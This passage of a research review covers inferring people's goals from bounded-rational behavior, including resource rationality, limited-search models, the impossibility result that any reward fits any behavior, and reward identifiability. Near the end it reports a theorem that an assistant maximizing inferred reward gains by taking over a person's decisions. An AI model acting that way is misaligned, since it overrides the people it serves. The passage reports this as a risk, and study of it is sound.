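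In a second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks. They guessed "pear" as soon as the agent had stacked all four letters, even though the order was wrong. The extended model again fit people's judgments better than the alternatives. In both experiments, people interpreted mistakes that the researchers had designed. The results are good evidence that people assume others' planning is limited, but they don't show how often real people make such mistakes.

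### Inferring each person's budget

SIPS assumes the same range of search budgets for everyone. Jacob and colleagues instead infer a *latent inference budget* for each person or group, meaning a hidden amount of computation that explains their behavior. Since the budget can vary from one decision to the next, the observer has to average over all its possible values:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | reward function, budget)

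The observer can avoid running the planner separately for each term by using an *anytime algorithm*, which improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. For example, a search that looks 20 steps ahead first has to look 1 step ahead, then 2, and so on. If the observer saves each intermediate answer, a single run of 20 steps supplies all 20 terms, whereas separate runs would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps.

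They first tried this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits of different value. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted the agents' next moves 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted rationality parameter. But the simulated agents decided exactly as the method assumes. The researchers attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of how much the exits were worth, and those values matter more than the budgets to an observer who wants to infer goals.

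The results on human data are much closer. In a color-naming game, a speaker describes one of three color patches so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener may call a purplish patch "blue" because another patch is more obviously purple. The budget is the number of rounds of this reasoning. In data from 948 games, the method identified the intended patch 84.0% of the time when the researchers grouped players by skill, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When they grouped by difficulty, the method did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7% against 83.5%. A model that interpreted every description literally achieved 83.3%, so there was little room for any theory of reasoning to improve accuracy.

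In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of human moves. A model that fitted a different search setting to each group of players predicted 43.8%, and a model without search predicted 42.1%.

The inferred budgets look sensible. The weakest speakers in the color game appeared to use words only literally, while better ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. In chess, inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. These patterns independently support treating the budget as a real property of how people think. They are weaker evidence about recovering goals, since every chess player in the data was assumed to want to win.

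### Unlisted goals and spoken instructions

Later work relaxed the requirement for a short list of goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word they are spelling. It can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allow, which gives between 145 and 807 candidates, depending on the blocks. Planning for all of them would be slow, so the model first proposes words that complete what is already on the table. If the agent has put I on top of N and K, "pink" is one such word. The model then checks each guess against the agent's actions. When the agent puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would not cover a letter they need.

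One hundred people played the same game. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap between the model's guesses and people's was 0.33–0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over all the words and 0.30–0.32 for guessing without the check. The model matched people best when it kept only two guesses at a time. The guesses of two halves of the human group overlapped by 0.44, so the model doesn't fully capture how people guess.

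Here the limits on computation are mainly the observer's. The model fit human guesses better when the researchers gave the imagined block-stacker a *larger* planning budget, and slightly worse when they replaced a simple search with A*. They suggest that people may not simulate the details of someone else's search when many goals are possible, which is a reason to be cautious about taking the steps of the 2020 model literally.

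An assistant can also use what a person says to narrow down their goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS, which assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and mentions only part of it. For example, someone might say "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to say those words if they had that plan in mind. Together with the person's movements, these estimates often show which key they mean. CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still plausible, so it can help before it is certain of the goal.

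An assistant that infers a person's goals while helping them also has to avoid learning from its own behavior. If it has stood still so far and treats its inaction as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS therefore updates only on what the person does and says. In the gem game and a simulated household, it inferred goals more accurately and helped more efficiently than both a system that used actions alone and one that followed instructions literally. It also outperformed GPT-4V, which newer language models have long since surpassed.

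### Forgetting, learning and varying foresight

People can also make mistakes because they misremember. *More Than Irrational* models this with a T-shaped maze, where an object in a side room shows the agent which end of the T to walk to. At every step, each memory of seeing the object has probability θ of being lost. The agent plans well given what it remembers, and it takes its own forgetfulness into account. With perfect memory, it glances at the object and leaves. At θ = 0.4 it stays to look several times, at θ = 0.7 it goes back to check, and at θ = 1 it guesses without looking.

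An observer who knows the goal and the maze can estimate θ from these habits. In simulations, the average error fell by 90% within 45 steps, although θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 were hard to tell apart for a while. The researchers then trained an assistant to use the estimates. It mostly left agents with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones, and told those with very poor memories where to go. All the agents were simulated, and the method does not infer goals. The work shows that going back to check can be a sign of poor memory, though an observer might mistake it for a change of mind.

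Several of these models still use the Boltzmann formula. The 2020 players carry out their plans exactly, but agents in CLIPS, the open-ended word game, the T-maze and Jacob and colleagues' mazes estimate the value of each action and then choose with Boltzmann noise. The estimate now comes from a limited search or a faulty memory. Some noise is useful because without it a single unplanned step would rule out the true goal, and Alanqary and colleagues' results suggest that such noise describes simple slips well.

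Noise in choices can even be the only evidence of how much someone values their second-best option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. In one version, the viewer is a *no-regret learner*, which means their average shortfall compared with always making the best choice shrinks toward zero. An observer can learn this viewer's favorite by assuming it is whatever they chose last, but can't count on learning more. Someone who watches only thrillers could have no regret whether they hate everything else or like all films equally.

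In the other version, the viewer's choices eventually follow a Boltzmann distribution, so the observer can infer the relative value of each kind of film from how often the viewer chooses it. If β is 1 and the viewer picks thrillers three times as often as comedies, thrillers are worth log 3, or about 1.1, more than comedies. These results are purely theoretical. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann version does not represent bounded rationality, because the viewer must eventually have perfect estimates of what every option is worth. They leave learners with limited computation to future work.

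A person's foresight can also change from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fit a single reward function together with several planners that count rewards over different numbers of steps. Rewards further ahead enter only through a learned estimate. A separate network decides how much weight each planner gets in each situation. They tested this on people crossing a simulated road and people overtaking on a simulated highway, and measured how often each method predicted the next action in episodes it had not seen:

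| Method | Road crossing (52 people) | Highway (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths that varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary within an episode accounts for three to four percentage points of the improvement. Plain imitation still predicts best, since it copies actions without having to infer a goal that explains them. The inferred depths are less reliable than the predictions. On the highway, estimates of how much a driver's foresight changed near another car were only weakly reproducible across training runs (0.17–0.28).

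The most telling result for goal inference is that a clearly better model of how people plan changed the predictions a good deal but the inferred reward functions only a little. Reward functions from the new and standard methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 on the road-crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task. For two training runs of the *same* method, the correlation was slightly higher on the road-crossing task, at about 0.80–0.85, and about the same on the highway task, at 0.83–0.88. Nobody knows these people's true reward functions, so the experiment can't show which method came closer to them.

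## Whether behavior can reveal both goals and mistakes

Researchers can check a model's predictions against what people do, but they have nothing comparable to check its account of people's goals against. If a driver lets a gap in the traffic go by, the data record the decision but not whether the driver was being cautious or failed to notice the gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that resource rationality can help an AI system tell the two apart. Their argument has four steps:

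1. Any list of known human biases will be incomplete.
2. A system that learns people's biases from data needs some constraint on what they can be.
3. A preference for simple explanations does not constrain them enough.
4. Resource rationality constrains them better, and so "may avoid" the problem.

Any list of human biases is almost certainly incomplete. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built early models that infer a person's goals together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Such models can only find the biases their designers put in. Inferring someone's values also requires knowing how strongly a bias affects each choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so an observer would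 need to correct for it by different amounts to work out what each was worth to the buyer.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2015. Suppose an AI system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, and must work out what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy* goal inference problem, and considers even this version unsolved. A perfectly accurate model of the person reproduces their mistakes. To do better than the person, the system has to know which parts of the behavior to discard, and making the model more accurate doesn't help identify them.

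Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a system could learn the biases too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt of this kind, in which a flexible model of the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to an agent that makes systematic errors. They call it promising, but starting from noisy rationality already assumes something about how people err.

### Any goal fits any behavior

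Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who already knows everything the person would do. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. They prove this simply by choosing the planner that produces the behavior whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

This is a problem for an AI system meant to help a person. The system's *regret* is the difference between the most reward it could have achieved for the person and the reward it does achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible regret. Since behavior excludes no reward function, the system can't rule out that this one is the person's.

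When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A version of the maze game with a single choice shows why preferring the simplest explanation fails. A player has one key. The left door leads toward the gem, but a second locked door is hidden behind it. The right door leads to another key and eventually to the gem. The player opens the left door.

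| How the player plans | What the player wants | What an AI would do to help |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a few steps ahead for the best result | The gem | Point out the right door |
| Opens the left door regardless of what they want | Nothing | Nothing in particular |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To open the left door (reward 1, otherwise 0) | Open the left door |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not to open the left door (reward −1, otherwise 0) | Keep the left door shut |
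| Searches a few steps ahead for the worst result | To avoid the gem | Keep the gem out of reach |

All five explanations predict the same move. The three in the middle are easy to construct for any behavior. Each needs a program that generates the behavior, plus a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function also generates the behavior. These absurd explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

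Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex, because it contains detailed information about how far each action falls short of the ideal. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker half of their case. The shortest program for a person's behavior might describe their goals and limits, in which case no explanation would be simpler than the sensible one. Even then, simplicity would not reliably separate it from the last row of the table, which reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse it back. The two differ in length by a few symbols, and which is shorter can depend on the programming language.

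Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help exclude the absurd explanations, even though this is closer to resource rationality, which takes into account the computation that thinking requires. A planner that ignores its reward function runs as fast as a program that simply produces the behavior. The two planners that look only at immediate reward would be slower if they computed the reward separately for each available action, because each computation requires working out what the person would do. But a planner that can read the reward program can recognize that the reward is computed from the person's behavior, and work out that behavior just once.

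### Why watching more situations does not help

Inverse reinforcement learning has long faced a milder ambiguity, which more varied data can resolve. Suppose the observer knows that a person plans perfectly apart from Boltzmann noise. In a world with three states and two actions, behavior supplies three independent numbers: the probability of taking the first action in each state. A reward function contains six. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the problem in economics and machine learning, give a formula for reward functions that produce the same behavior:

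r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here r is the original reward for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount on future rewards, h is any function that assigns a number to each state, and E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the possible next states. The person gains h on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so the extra terms cancel along any route and don't affect which route is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that this is the only ambiguity left if the observer knows how the world responds to actions and how the person discounts the future.

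*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that an observer can always explain a person's behavior by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 who considers only the next step then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(log π) = π, where π is the observed frequency. Looking further ahead doesn't change these probabilities, because every state has a value of zero under this reward. This is the noisy version of explaining a player's choice of door by assuming that they wanted to open that door.

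*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any behavior that gives every action some chance can therefore be modeled as noisily optimal. A perfect fit is no evidence that people choose this way, and if they don't, the inferred reward may differ from their actual one.

Observing behavior in new situations helps distinguish between reward functions, because those that predict the same behavior in one maze can predict different behavior when the doors lead somewhere else. Rawat and Rust report a proof that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different rules determines the reward function up to a constant. They also report that observing experts with different planning horizons reveals both their rewards and how they discount the future. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learning system varies the situation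 another player faces to learn more about that player's rewards.

All these results assume that the person is rational or noisily rational. Without that assumption, watching the person in new situations doesn't rule out the absurd explanations, because a planner that ignores its reward function can open the left door in one maze and the right door in the next. Even Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows what the person would do in every maze, can't rule them out.

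### What resource rationality rules out

Neither the 2024 paper nor Armstrong and Mindermann's checks resource rationality against the absurd explanations one by one. Doing so gives a mixed result. Accounting for the effort of thinking does not rule out any of them, because opening the left door without a thought takes as little effort as a decision can, and searching for the worst result takes as much effort as searching for the best.

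The key assumption is that people use their thinking to get what they want. This rules out the player who opens the left door regardless of what they want, and both players who seek the result they like least.

Resource rationality alone would favor the explanation that the player simply wants to open the left door. Such a player gets exactly what they want after one step of thought, so measured by benefit minus the effort of thinking, they do better than a player who wanted the gem and failed. The observer therefore also has to restrict what people might want.

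Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize this problem later in their paper. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more, or they may assign a utility of 1 to buying exactly that sequence of fruit. If any utility function is allowed, the purchases fit both explanations. Ruling out utility functions that are too hard to compute doesn't help, since the second one only requires checking a short list. The experiments with mazes and lettered blocks avoided the problem by allowing only certain kinds of goal, such as reaching a gem or spelling an English word.

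A preference for simple goals would be a more general restriction. Armstrong and Mindermann object that limiting only the complexity of the reward function achieves nothing, because the simplest goal is to want nothing. Their objection no longer applies if the observer also assumes that people try to get what they want. Together, the two assumptions rule out all the absurd explanations in the table or, if the behavior is complicated, make them very unlikely.

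They are less effective at ruling out small additions to a sensible goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a player who wants only the gem opens the left door by mistake 30% of the time. A player who wants the gem but also enjoys opening left doors always opens it, and the observer initially considers this player 1,000 times less likely. After five left doors in a row, mistakes are still the more likely explanation, by about 2.4 to 1 (0.3⁵ = 0.0024, against 0.001). After six, the observer thinks it more likely that the player enjoys opening left doors, by about 1.4 to 1.

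The 2020 maze model is vulnerable to this problem because its players draw a new search budget each time they plan, which makes a long run of the same mistake improbable. An observer who allows for people who *always* search only a few steps would expect the mistake to recur. However long they watched, though, that observer could not distinguish such a player from one who enjoys left doors, because the two behave identically in this maze.

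Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which goals are likely, or about what counts as reasonable behavior, that observation alone can't supply. Resource rationality is a proposal for one such assumption, so it is consistent with their theorem, which shows that an observer needs assumptions of this kind. They also point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some normative assumptions.

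That agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They cite another in which people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two observers could both assume that people try to get what they want and still disagree about what counts as a mistake.

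Armstrong and Mindermann's doubts about resource rationality still stand. They worry that it would be hard to apply and that it ties human goals to those of evolution. Christiano has a similar worry about evolution, and thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing is "something like 'reproductive success.'"

The best reply is to use the theory only for the limits on people's thinking, and to measure those limits where the goal is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study that uses a known goal to learn about beliefs. Professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, so the researchers could infer from where the players served how they thought each direction would affect their chances. But limits measured on a tennis court may reveal little about how someone chooses a career. Christiano likewise accepts that simple models of error can work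 for driving somewhere, but doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company.

### Whether it is a fair standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ethical argument for assuming resource rationality is partly that assuming simplicity instead would reduce a person to a physical mechanism, without looking for their reasons or forgiving their mistakes. Since an observer has to assume something, it is reasonable to prefer an assumption that treats people with respect, but that doesn't make the resulting conclusions true. For example, someone who works late every night may say that their family comes first. A forgiving observer infers that they keep underestimating how long the work will take, but they may just prefer being at work.

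Decisions made after longer thought get more weight because, in the models, a longer search makes a player's choice depend more on what they want, so an observer can learn more from it. Outside the models, however, a slow choice may be a careful one, or it may mean that the person hardly minds which option they get. In the experiment with tilted bars that Xing analyzed, people took longest when the two options were about equally good.

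Allowing for people's mistakes when inferring their goals can also lead an AI system to interfere with them more. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is not fully rational, a system that maximizes the person's inferred reward and can take over their decisions will achieve more reward by taking over than by leaving them alone. The more mistakes the system identifies, the more it gains by taking over. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that an assistant should follow the norms of its role instead of maximizing inferred preferences, but this answer does not depend on resource rationality.

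### Evidence beyond the choices themselves

An observer can tell apart the two players who keep opening left doors by giving them tasks of varied difficulty. In an easy maze, with the second locked door in plain view, the short-sighted player chooses the right-hand door and the one who enjoys left doors may not. The pair of mazes with orange and blue exits worked in the same way. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the observer assumes that people keep the same goals from one maze to the next and that limited foresight matters less in easy tasks.

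Knowing how a person reasons can help reveal their goals even from a single choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it. Bob is very unlikely to have that pair, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he had the better hand. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

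An observer who could see whether Alice's reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner would know which explanation was right. This requires knowing what the parts of her reasoning represent, which is hard for a computer program and harder for a brain. In practice, an observer could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting her actions would still require assumptions about how she plans.

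Alice's case also shows how much depends on beliefs, which behavior may not reveal even when the goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem in AI systems. In a hypothetical example, a medical AI chooses the best treatment for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It knows exactly how well each treatment works in its current patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far, but they favor opposite treatments for the new patients. An observer can sometimes rule out particular choices in a new setting, but can't rule out either treatment in this example.

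A system that can't identify a single reward function may still be able to act sensibly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose that it keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across them. More evidence can narrow the set of reward functions. The size of the worst-case loss also shows whether the system has enough evidence to act or should gather more first.

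If the person might have any planner, the set contains every reward function, and the worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Assumptions about how people plan and what they might want can make the set much smaller. If the only remaining possibilities are that the player wants the gem or that they enjoy opening left doors, an assistant can mention the second locked door. That helps if the player wants the gem and does the player almost no harm if they enjoy opening left doors.
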